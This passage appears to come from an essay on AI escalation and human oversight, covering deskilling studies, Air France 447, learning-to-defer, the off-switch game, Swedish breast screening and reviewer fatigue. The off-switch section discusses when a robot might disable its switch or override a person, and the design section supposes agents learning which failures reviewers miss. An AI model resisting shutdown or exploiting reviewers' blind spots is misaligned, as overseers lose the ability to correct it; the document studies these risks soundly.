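The closest thing to a replication of the Polish study came from Norway in June 2026, and Yuichi Mori co-wrote both papers. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

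| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before, but the trial was too small to rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval allows a rate after AI of about 23% to 31%, so they could have lost five percentage points, nearly as much as the Polish doctors. They had also gained nothing from the software, so perhaps they never came to rely on it. The less experienced doctors were, on average, about 17 months further into the study in the last phase than in the first, and what they learned in that time could have hidden a loss.

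Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may be temporary and fade some time after doctors stop using AI. In an experiment that both teams cite, doctors' eyes moved over less of the image when AI was helping them. A doctor used to waiting for the software's markings might search less actively on a day without them, even though she still has the ability. A reminder might correct this lapse of attention, while a lost ability takes practice to rebuild.

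A longer study also found no decline in adenoma detection without AI, and doctors who had been good at it from the start improved. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,356 examinations with AI to 2,356 similar ones without it over three years at one Japanese hospital. The study was not randomised, and it excluded examinations by novices. The research team included developers of the AI system, according to an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*.

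The detection rate may be a poor measure of skill, because it could hold steady while a doctor became worse at finding serious growths. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, notes that doctors found large adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often without AI, and cancers more than twice as often. The letter interprets this as AI drawing doctors' attention to tiny, mostly harmless growths at the expense of serious ones. The two sets of patients may also have differed in ways that the matching missed.

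*Augmentation or erosion*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study. That result is worrying, but it has several other possible explanations, and two other studies found no loss of skill.

### What pilots forget

Airline pilots have long worked with automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. They varied how much automation the pilots could use, graded their flying and asked what they were thinking about as they flew.

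The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even those who said they seldom practised, but they had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Without a map display, some lost track of where the aircraft was or did not know which navigational step came next, and some did not recognise that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more when the automation was on tended to do worse on these tasks.

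The experiment had only 16 pilots and no record of how well they had flown years earlier, so it could not measure decline directly. Wandering attention may have weakened the pilots' skills, or less able pilots may pay less attention. Budzyń and colleagues also cite a 2016 study as evidence that heavy automation has diminished manual skill. Still, the difference that Casner and colleagues found between manual and cognitive skills matters for escalation, because a person who receives a problem from an AI system usually has to make a judgement, and the pilots had kept their judgement less well than their manual skill.

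### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, France's air accident investigator, published its final report in 2012.

The aircraft was flying at 35,000 feet at night, with two co-pilots in the cockpit while the captain rested. The speed readings became inconsistent, probably because ice crystals had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot and the automatic thrust control disconnected. The flight computers also switched to a mode that no longer protected the aircraft against a stall, in which the wings stop producing enough lift.

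One co-pilot took the controls and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. A warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Valid speed readings had returned within about a minute of the autopilot disconnecting, and the captain came back to the cockpit about half a minute after that, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the crew lost the autopilot.

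The co-pilots noticed that they had lost their speed readings but did not connect this with the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which tells pilots to fly by pitch and engine thrust instead. They had to work out what had failed while flying an aircraft that needed gentle handling. Bainbridge had described the same difficulty in industrial plants, where manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who must take over at once has to act on very little information. She also gave an aircraft in flight as an example of a system that people have to stabilise because they cannot shut it down.

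Lost flying skills alone do not explain the crash. The BEA found that the co-pilots had never been trained in manual handling at high altitude, so they had never acquired that part of the skill. It also found that their division of work broke down after the surprise, and that the cockpit did not clearly display the speed discrepancy the computers had detected. Some of the guidance on their displays may have encouraged them to keep the nose up. The stall warning was also confusing. It stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computers rejected it as invalid, and could start again when a pilot correctly lowered the nose.

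Other crews had lost their airspeed readings on similar aircraft and landed safely, although the BEA found that crews had repeatedly failed to apply the procedure. The sudden handover therefore did not make the crash inevitable, but it left the crew very little time to recover from their own mistakes and those of the designers and the people responsible for training.

Most escalation happens under easier conditions. If the specialist with 20 cases a year spent an hour reconstructing what had happened in each, she would use 20 hours, much less time than she saves on the 1,980 cases she no longer handles. This works only if the system can stop safely while she reads and she can understand what it has done, which can be difficult even when she was present throughout.

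Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested this with 54 computer science students who built a web game based on noughts and crosses. Some worked with an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write most of the code themselves. Afterwards, the students answered questions about their own code while seeing only a few extracts of it. They then had 20 minutes to add features, with only the chatbot to help.

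Students with the agent did better on the first task but much worse on the questions. When they had to extend the code without the agent, they scored only slightly higher than the others, and they scored lower once Balepur and colleagues controlled for the quality of the code they started with. The agent had left them with better code, but they were less able to work with it. The agent users who pasted in the task text as a prompt or accepted edits automatically tended to understand least.

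This was mainly a loss of situation awareness. The students did not know what was in their own program, but an hour or so with an agent can hardly have made them worse programmers. They had no warning that they would be tested on the code, so they may have read it less carefully than a professional who expects to maintain a program. But users who let an agent work by itself, as many do with Claude Code, may be in a similar position when it stops to ask about code they have not read.

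### Newcomers

Experienced specialists can lose skills they learned by doing the work themselves, but if AI does that work from the start, the next specialists may never learn those skills.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 mostly junior programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to them. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that saw their code and could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on concepts, reading code and finding errors, which Shen and Tamkin consider important for supervising AI-written code.

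According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished slightly faster, but the difference was not significant, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to resolve them alone.

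Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who had it write code and then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86%, while those who delegated the work to it scored below 40%. But these groups were small, and people chose their own methods, so those who asked for explanations may have been better learners anyway. The quiz also came immediately after a single session, so it cannot show whether the AI group would have caught up after a month of using the library at work.

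Most of the junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said that they learned less deeply with AI than they would by reading and by trial and error. In 12 of 13 accounts, juniors had stopped asking senior colleagues how to implement something or which library to use. They still asked about business rules, project conventions and the overall design of the software. Answering those questions could be a good use of a senior colleague's time, because escalated problems often depend on such matters. But if juniors no longer ask about implementation, gaps in their basic skills could go unnoticed.

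People can also learn skills by working with AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI and three who had learned without it. In the first 1,000 examinations each doctor did without AI after training, the AI-trained group found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the other group. The AI-trained doctors also took slightly longer over each examination, perhaps because they had learned to look carefully from the software's frequent alerts.

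This result is weaker than the 6,000 patients make it look, because it compares two groups of only three doctors with different AI training. Orzeszko and colleagues cite earlier research in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%. If doctors' rates have a standard deviation of six percentage points, the difference between the two groups' averages has a standard error of about five points, so chance could easily produce a gap of this size.

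Still, the contrast with the programmers makes sense, because the colonoscopy trainee does the whole examination herself and gets feedback when the software points out a growth she can then examine, whereas the programming assistant could do the task for the programmer. An escalation system that silently handles routine cases gives a newcomer even less to learn from, since she never sees those cases. She might learn more if she could study how the system resolved them, but no study mentioned above tested this.

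Ordinary records of AI use are not enough to determine how common the problem is. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that such records capture people's use of existing skills far better than their formation of new ones. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but not at the scale of companies' current AI use. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning widely.

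### Skills that people may no longer need

Losing a skill is not always harmful. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz, partly because anyone can quickly correct a syntax mistake with an AI query or a web search. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that the colonoscopy results may reflect "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and may give more attention to others, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. They consider this unsafe only if an institution fails to preserve the abilities it needs when the automation is absent, degraded or misleading.

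How much harm a lost skill does depends partly on how often AI is available. Suppose, as in the Polish study, that doctors' unaided detection rate falls by 6 percentage points after they start using AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 points. If that gain is on top of the doctors' original performance, patients benefit overall as long as AI is on in more than about 43% of examinations. But if the unaided detection rate of the doctors in those trials had already fallen by 6 points, AI's gain over their original performance is only 2.1 points, and it would have to be on in more than about 74% of examinations for patients to benefit overall.

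A hospital that always uses AI might therefore accept some loss of unaided skill if it has a plan for software failures. It should be more reluctant to let staff lose the ability to notice when the software is wrong. A bank doesn't need its clerks to add up columns of figures by hand, but they still need to recognize an absurd total, and they may have learned to do that by adding up columns.

### When skill loss becomes loss of control

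A specialist whose unaided performance has fallen may still be in control. Suppose a system would decide 55% of the cases it escalates correctly, and the specialist used to decide 85% of them correctly. If lack of practice reduces her accuracy to 75%, she makes ten more mistakes in every 100 cases than she used to, but still gets 20 more right than the system would. If her accuracy falls to 55%, sending her the cases does not improve the results on average, although she is still responsible for them.

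Control requires both accuracy and what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call tracking. A researcher could test for tracking with pairs of payments that differ only in whether the payee is the customer's builder or a swindler posing as the builder. A clerk who releases both payments in a pair, or refuses both, fails the test, even though half her decisions are correct.

A convincing study would have to test people on the kind of case the system hands over, with the time and information they would have at work. It would need a comparison group with a similar workload, which the Polish study lacked, and enough time to distinguish lost ability from lapses of attention. It would also have to include other safeguards, such as a colleague the specialist can consult. A clerk who knows she is out of practice and calls a fraud expert keeps the payment under human control, but one who does not realise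 how much she has forgotten may confidently make the wrong decision.

None of the colonoscopy, pilot or programming studies does all of this. In the colonoscopy studies, the doctor carries out every examination with or without the software, so they measure how people work after getting used to a machine's help, not how they handle escalated cases. A specialist who gets only the hardest 1% of cases loses far more practice than those doctors did, and her skill may decline further.

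## When asking a person improves the outcome

The loss of human skill undermines escalation only when the system asks a person because that person is better at the task. Systems also ask people for facts or access the systems lack, for a preference, or for authorization to go ahead.

When a bank holds a payment, all four needs can arise. The customer knows whether she has met the man she is paying, information the bank's program lacks. Only she can say whether she would rather pay her builder late than skip an extra check. The bank has authorised its clerk, but not the program, to refuse a customer's instruction. An experienced clerk may also recognise a scammer's story that the program would miss.

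Of these, only the need for skill disappears as machines improve. A better program draws better conclusions from the information it has, so one day it may detect swindles more reliably than any clerk. But better reasoning won't reveal a password or what was said in a conversation that nobody recorded. A program can predict the customer's preference from her past payments, but she may have changed her mind, or have no preference until somebody asks. And even an accurate program has the right to refuse her instructions only if the bank or the law grants it.

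People can choose to reduce the other needs. A bank can give the program more data, a customer can leave standing instructions, and a legislature can let software make certain decisions. A more capable program will also find more facts by itself before it asks. If it learns to telephone the customer, it no longer needs a clerk to make the call, though it still has to ask the customer.

In most of the stops that Anthropic recorded in Claude Code, such as those to clarify a request or get a password, the user did not need to be a better programmer than Claude to help. Stops to offer a choice between approaches are harder to classify, because the answer can depend on the user's expertise as well as her taste.

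The reason for asking also determines whom to ask. If the question is what a customer wants, the customer can answer it better than a clerk can, even a clerk who is good at detecting fraud. In Austin, the Waymo car's software prompted a remote assistant to say whether a school bus had active signals. She had no special authority over the bus and was looking through the car's cameras, so her answer was useful only if she could interpret the scene better than the software could.

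### Learning to defer

When a system asks for skill, it should compare its own chance of error with the person's. The basic threshold rule considers only the system's confidence and assumes that the reviewer is always right. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed a method they call learning to defer, in which developers train a model on past cases that include the person's decisions. For each case $i$, the model either decides ($s_i = 0$) or passes the case on ($s_i = 1$). If $\ell_{M,i}$ is the cost of the model's error on that case and $\ell_{D,i}$ the cost of the person's, training minimises

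$$\sum_i \left[(1-s_i)\,\ell_{M,i} + s_i\,\ell_{D,i}\right].$$

Chow's reject option replaces the person's loss on each case, $\ell_{D,i}$, with a fixed penalty. Madras and colleagues prove that the two approaches are equivalent if her loss is the same on every case, for instance because she never makes errors. Otherwise, a system with a fixed penalty sends her some cases that she handles worse than the model would.

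Their example is a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. It learns that it often misses melanomas without pigment, so it passes possible cases to a doctor. But if the doctor misses even more of them, the model should decide itself, even when it is uncertain. It should also give the doctor some cases it is fairly confident about, if the doctor knows that illness well.

The same applies to the bank. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its program is unsure about 200 payments, half to new tradesmen and half to investment schemes.

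| | Program right | Clerk right |
|---|---|---|
| 100 payments to tradesmen | 70 | 90 |
| 100 payments to investment schemes | 60 | 50 |
| All 200 | 130 | 140 |

With a confidence threshold of 75%, the program would send the clerk all 200 payments, and she would get 140 right. If it sends her only the payments to tradesmen, the clerk and the program together get 150 right, which is more than either could get alone.

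Training such a system raised a technical problem. A small change to a model usually leaves its number of mistakes unchanged, so the count gives a training algorithm no direction in which to improve. Developers therefore minimise a smoother substitute. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found a substitute that is consistent, meaning that with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising it also minimises the combined errors of the system and the expert. Their method treats "defer" as one more answer the model can give, and counts it as correct whenever the expert was right. For a case with visible features $x$, the ideal system then defers if

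$$P(\text{expert right} \mid x) > P(\text{system right} \mid x).$$

To estimate how well the expert decides, the system needs records of her decisions on every kind of case, including those it will later handle itself. Once the system is in use, she decides only the cases it passes on, so its records of her decisions on the other kinds go out of date. If her skill fades or a novice replaces her, the system will overestimate the ability of the person it defers to. More recent research, including *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), deals with experts who vary.

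Madras and colleagues tested their method on simulated decision-makers, some accurate, some strongly biased and some inconsistent, because real records of decisions were hard to obtain and evaluate. The method made the combined system more accurate, fairer or both, even with biased or inconsistent decision-makers. The simulations also assumed that the decision-maker had information the model lacked, so part of the benefit of deferring came from that information rather than skill.

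Learning to defer can also take decisions away from people. If a doctor's decisions are biased against a group of patients, Madras and colleagues would have a less biased model defer to the doctor less often for those patients. That may well be right, but the system measures the doctor's accuracy against the answers recorded in its training data, so it would also stop deferring to a doctor who disagreed with those answers for good reason. Whoever chooses the data and the measure of error therefore has considerable control over which cases people get to decide.

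### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked when a machine would have reason to let a person stop it. In their game, a robot can act immediately without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. Its designers built it to do what is best for her, but it does not know exactly what that is.

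If a person always makes the choice that is best for her, a robot never does worse by waiting for her decision. She will allow the action if it is good for her and switch the robot off if it is bad. Even a highly confident robot gains from waiting, as long as it assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

People make mistakes, however. In a simple version of the game, the action is worth +1 with probability $P$ and −1 otherwise, and stopping is worth 0. Acting without asking then yields $P - (1-P) = 2P - 1$ on average. Suppose the person makes the wrong choice at a rate $e$, whether the action is good or bad. She allows a good action with probability $1-e$ and a bad one with probability $e$, so asking yields

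$$P(1-e) - (1-P)\,e = P - e.$$

Asking is better than acting when $P - e > 2P - 1$, that is, when $e < 1 - P$.

| Chance that the action is good | Acting yields | Asking someone who errs 10% of the time yields | Asking pays if the person errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 40% |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.70 | 20% |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 10% |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.85 | 5% |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.89 | 1% |

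(Below 50%, the robot would do better to stop than to act, so asking pays if $e < P$.)

The same person, with the same competence, can therefore improve a weak machine's results and worsen a strong machine's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the extreme example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch, because the car is fairly good at determining what it should do and the toddler is not.

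The calculation uses the robot's own estimate of $P$, so overconfidence distorts the result, as it does with the threshold rule. A robot that estimates 95% when the true probability is 80% will not ask someone who errs 10% of the time, and it averages 0.60 instead of 0.70. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct, while an underconfident one will be ineffective. The robot may have no incentive to respect an off switch when its estimate is wrong, which is when people need the switch most.

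The kind of mistake the person makes also matters. Someone who allows everything stops no actions, good or bad, so asking her yields $2P - 1$, the same as not asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Under their formula, someone who errs 27% of the time when the stake is 1 would err only 0.7% of the time when it is 5. But Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands planted among their prompts. People cannot take more care over a serious decision if they do not recognise that it is serious. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any pattern of human error and any beliefs the robot might hold, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

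The game ignores the time a person spends on a review. If that time is worth $c$, asking improves the outcome only when $e + c < 1 - P$. The robot also makes only one decision, so it can't use her answer to do better next time. She is its only source of information, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, gather information and then decide for itself. The game also assumes that the robot aims to do what is best for her, so the result offers no reassurance about a machine with other aims.

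Most importantly, the game assigns no value to human authority in itself. The person's answer matters only as evidence of what is good for her, so a robot that could predict this better than she can would have no reason to ask. But most people would say that a patient has the right to refuse an operation that would help her, and a customer to give her savings to a cousin the bank thinks is unreliable, even if these are bad decisions.

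We could add a value $v$ for letting the person decide. Asking would then be worthwhile when the person's error rate $e$ is less than $1 - P + v$, where $P$ is the robot's confidence that it is right. With $P = 0.95$ and $v = 0.2$, the person could err up to 25% of the time instead of 5%. But the robot would still override the person whenever it expected to gain enough. If the person has a right to make the decision, the designer has to prevent such overrides with a condition that applies however confident the robot is, such as the lists of irreversible actions that some agents already have.

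### Breast screening in Sweden

A large trial of breast screening in Sweden shows how well machines and people can divide a task when both are good at it. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram (a breast X-ray) in the Swedish programme. The trial changed this for half the women, as Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*.

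An AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read each examination scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10. The system also flagged the riskiest 1% of examinations, and the radiologists had instructions to call the women in this group back for more tests unless the alarm was obviously false. The radiologists could see every score. For scores of 8 and above, they first read the images unaided and then looked at marks the system had placed on suspicious areas.

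Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the trial's final results in January in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to screening with AI or to screening by two radiologists without it. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the two radiologists. The table also includes workload and recall figures from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and counts of cancers found between screenings from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

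| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 | |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 | significant |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 | not significant |
| Share of cancers detected | 80.5% | 73.8% | significant |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% | not significant |
| Women called back for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 | not significant |
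| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | 44.2% fewer |

Radiologists working with AI made about 181 readings for each cancer they found, compared with 419 for those without it.

The trial's main aim was to check that the new method did not increase the rate of cancers appearing between screenings. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This rules out the 20% increase the researchers had set as the limit, but does not show an improvement. Cancers that appeared between screenings were less often invasive or large in the AI group, but Gommers and colleagues report those differences only descriptively.

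The higher detection rate also needs careful interpretation, because finding a harmless cancer raises it as much as finding a dangerous one. The rate is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of that number and the cancers that appeared later, so $338/(338+82)$ with AI. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Screening presumably found many of the others earlier, which may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. *Augmentation or erosion* points out that none of the trial's main reports measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis.

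The result was probably good partly because the AI never closed a case by itself. Every woman's images went to at least one radiologist, so a person had a chance to catch even the errors the AI made with high confidence. In the earlier bank example, by contrast, nobody looked at the 900 payments for which the program had high confidence. The Swedish system escalated cases only for a second opinion, and it still saved more than 48,000 readings.

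Of the 16 radiologists who took part, 12 read at least 5,000 examinations a year, and only those with more than two years' experience could read alone. All the reading took place at one hospital unit, with one AI product. The trial introduced the risk scores and the marks together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

Screening programmes elsewhere have reported similar gains. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in a German study of 463,094 women, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. In Denmark, the rate rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings with AI. Neither study randomised women, so other differences could have contributed. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that England is starting a trial with nearly 700,000 women over three years.

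AI support does not always help radiologists find more cancer. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes a test in which half of 758 examinations showed cancer, far more than in real screening. After discussing their readings, radiologists found 81% of the cancers without AI and 75% with it, although AI raised the share of healthy women they correctly cleared from 67% to 86%. The developers had set the AI to match radiologists in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, which may have made the readers in the test too reluctant to flag cancer. A system that escalates only its hardest cases could create a similar mismatch, because problems are also unusually common in those cases.

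Radiologists may not keep their advantage in skill. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists, within the margin the researchers had set for calling it no worse. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, which covers 115,973 cases, reports that an AI system detected a larger share of cancers than the first reader, the second reader or their joint decision. It would also have called back 6.5% of women, compared with 5.5% for the first reader.

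Even if AI becomes better than people at reading images, screening will still need people for other tasks. The Swedish programme calls back women who report a symptom such as a lump if their images are not clearly normal, and the AI cannot detect a lump that a woman has felt but that does not appear in her images. Somebody also has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable for each extra cancer found. More accurate image reading does not settle that question, because it depends on preferences and on who has the authority to decide.

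People may not benefit from using a machine that is better than they are. *Augmentation or erosion* cites a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed patients from written case descriptions. Doctors with access to GPT-4, a language model from 2023, scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 92%. So putting a doctor in charge of the answer seems to have lowered the score by about 16 points, but this was only one trial, and the doctors could not examine or question the patients.

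### When checking is easier than solving

Someone who could not have found an answer may still be able to check it, as anyone can test whether a key opens a door without knowing how to cut keys. Suppose a specialist needs $S$ hours to solve a problem and $C$ hours to check the machine's answer, and the machine is right with probability $p$. If she solves the problem herself whenever the answer fails her check, the expected time is $C + (1-p)S$. This is less than $S$ when

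$$p > \frac{C}{S}.$$

If solving takes ten hours and checking takes one, using the machine saves time as long as it is right more than 10% of the time. If checking takes eight hours, the machine has to be right more than 80% of the time. The formula assumes that she catches every error, which is realistic for the key but less so for a long report.

In a recent extreme example from mathematics, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, on 20 November 2026. He had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. It is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. At ten seconds a line, a person would need about 24 working years to read it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that experts certified the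 proof as correct the next day.

They could do this so quickly because people had to read only a tiny part of it. Software can confirm that a proof establishes a given statement, but people have to judge whether that statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis. Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the statement, which was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. It was written more than a year before the proof appeared, in a project that *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes, so nobody could have worded it to suit the proof.

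Software did the rest of the checking. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem exactly matched the statement in Mathlib, and several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been mathematically proved unable to accept a false proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check of all 175,187 files, which found that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

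People therefore knew the proof was correct before they understood it. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, which he drafted with several AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November but still depended on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove outright. Mathematicians don't need the guide to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they do need it to use the ideas behind the proof.

Few escalated problems are stated this exactly. Nobody has written a definition of a genuine payment that a computer could check, and the clerk's phone call is a useful check only because the customer has information the program doesn't have. When nobody can say in advance exactly what would count as a good answer, checking an answer can require nearly as much expertise as solving the problem.

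In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when a model's data have changed. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of access to Claude Opus 4.8, and additional computing power for experiments. An author of each paper then reviewed the result as if for a leading conference.

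The agents did all the engineering without human help, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to faulty computing environments. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had tried a few signals inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap". The agents had not hidden their failures, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had misrepresented their data.

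Automated reviewers noticed many of the same flaws as the human reviewers. The agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance, so in one sense the AI was better at checking research than at doing it. But the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. The human reviewers knew which flaws were fatal, while the automated reviews mixed these with many minor complaints. Kirgis and colleagues caution that because both papers were bad, they cannot tell whether the automated reviewers recognised poor work or would have rejected anything.

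The study covered only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, but stronger models released since then may do better.

The reviews took days, and the reviewers could judge the work so well because they had spent months on the same questions. Their check was also the easier kind, since one fatal flaw is enough to reject a paper, while accepting one requires confidence that it has none. As agents' papers improve, their remaining mistakes will probably be harder to find, and reviewers will need more of the expertise that comes from doing the research.

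## Design measures meant to keep reviewers effective

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising AI agents weakens the attention, judgement and expertise it requires. An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so reviewers come to rely on quick signs of quality, such as fluent wording or a passed test. They also get less practice at the slower thinking that would reveal a mistake.

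Mitchell and colleagues worry that this could make the systems worse too. Developers often train models on people's ratings and judge agents partly by how often users approve their actions. If a tired reviewer approves a plan because its summary sounds confident, and the developer counts that approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The next reviewer will then find mistakes harder to spot. An agent might also learn which failures people tend to miss.

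A system might learn very little from an approval. At the approval rates Anthropic reported, an agent that received one point per approval would average 0.86 points per dangerous command and about 0.97 per ordinary one. The two figures come from different groups of people, and Mitchell and colleagues present the feedback loop as a possibility, not an observation.

Under the proposed remedies, developers would add friction that makes people think before they approve, choose carefully which decisions need a person, and monitor how well people are reviewing. Employers would provide training, breaks, rotation and regular practice without AI, choose reviewers who know the subject and do not benefit from approving, and drop targets that reward speed. Waymo, for example, might stop measuring its remote assistants on handling time.

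Some people expect users to adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupt more often suggests that users do adapt somewhat. Others think better explanations and logs will be enough. Mitchell and colleagues reply that these help, but that reading them takes attention that users are already running out of.

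The remaining objection is that better-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated such AI and that training on inattentive people's ratings will not produce it. Their answer is less convincing against the narrower claim that software can already review routine actions better than people do, as Anthropic's classifier did. But they also recommend automatic checks before human review, so they can accept this claim and still want to protect people's ability to decide the remaining cases. Their paper tests none of the remedies, so evidence on whether they work has to come from elsewhere.

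### Fewer requests

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a typical scheme for sorting requests by risk and reversibility. The agent runs web searches and reads files without asking, and the system logs what it did. For medium-risk actions, the user gets a notification and perhaps 30 seconds to cancel. The agent has to wait for approval only if an action is high-risk, irreversible or expensive. Medium-risk actions therefore go ahead unless the user objects, an arrangement called "on the loop" rather than "in the loop", and a user who is away from her desk during the cancellation window can't stop them.

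The guide also suggests that a system could learn the tiers from the user's behaviour, and stop asking about web searches if the user always approves them. This is sensible for web searches, but a user who approves everything because she is tired would teach the system to stop asking for approval at all.

The type of action is an imperfect guide to risk, because deleting the only copy of a file is riskier than deleting one that has a backup. *Let the Agent Do It?* therefore suggests that approval prompts show whether the user could undo the action, with stronger warnings for actions that can't be undone. The typical prompt shows only a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

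Yan's experiment with a simulated agent tested whether people judge requests better when they get fewer of them. For one group, a model reviewed the agent's 18 actions first. It let eight through and asked the person about the other ten, which included all seven that went beyond the task. As a result, 70% of the prompts this group saw deserved a refusal, compared with 39% for people who saw every action. Yet this group refused slightly fewer of the seven improper actions, so removing most of the harmless prompts did not make people more careful with the rest.

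People with standing rules also spent slightly less time on permissions, an average of 129 seconds including setup, compared with 142 seconds for those who approved each action, but the difference could be due to chance. Yan expects the savings to grow with longer use, because users set the rules only once. The simulated day was too short to tire anyone, so the experiment cannot show how much sorting would help someone who faces hundreds of prompts.

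### Evidence that does not come from the agent

Users often judge an agent's work by the summary it writes at the end. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such summaries with logs that software recorded automatically during real programming sessions. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical summary made four claims. On average, the summaries referred to 9.4% of the actions.

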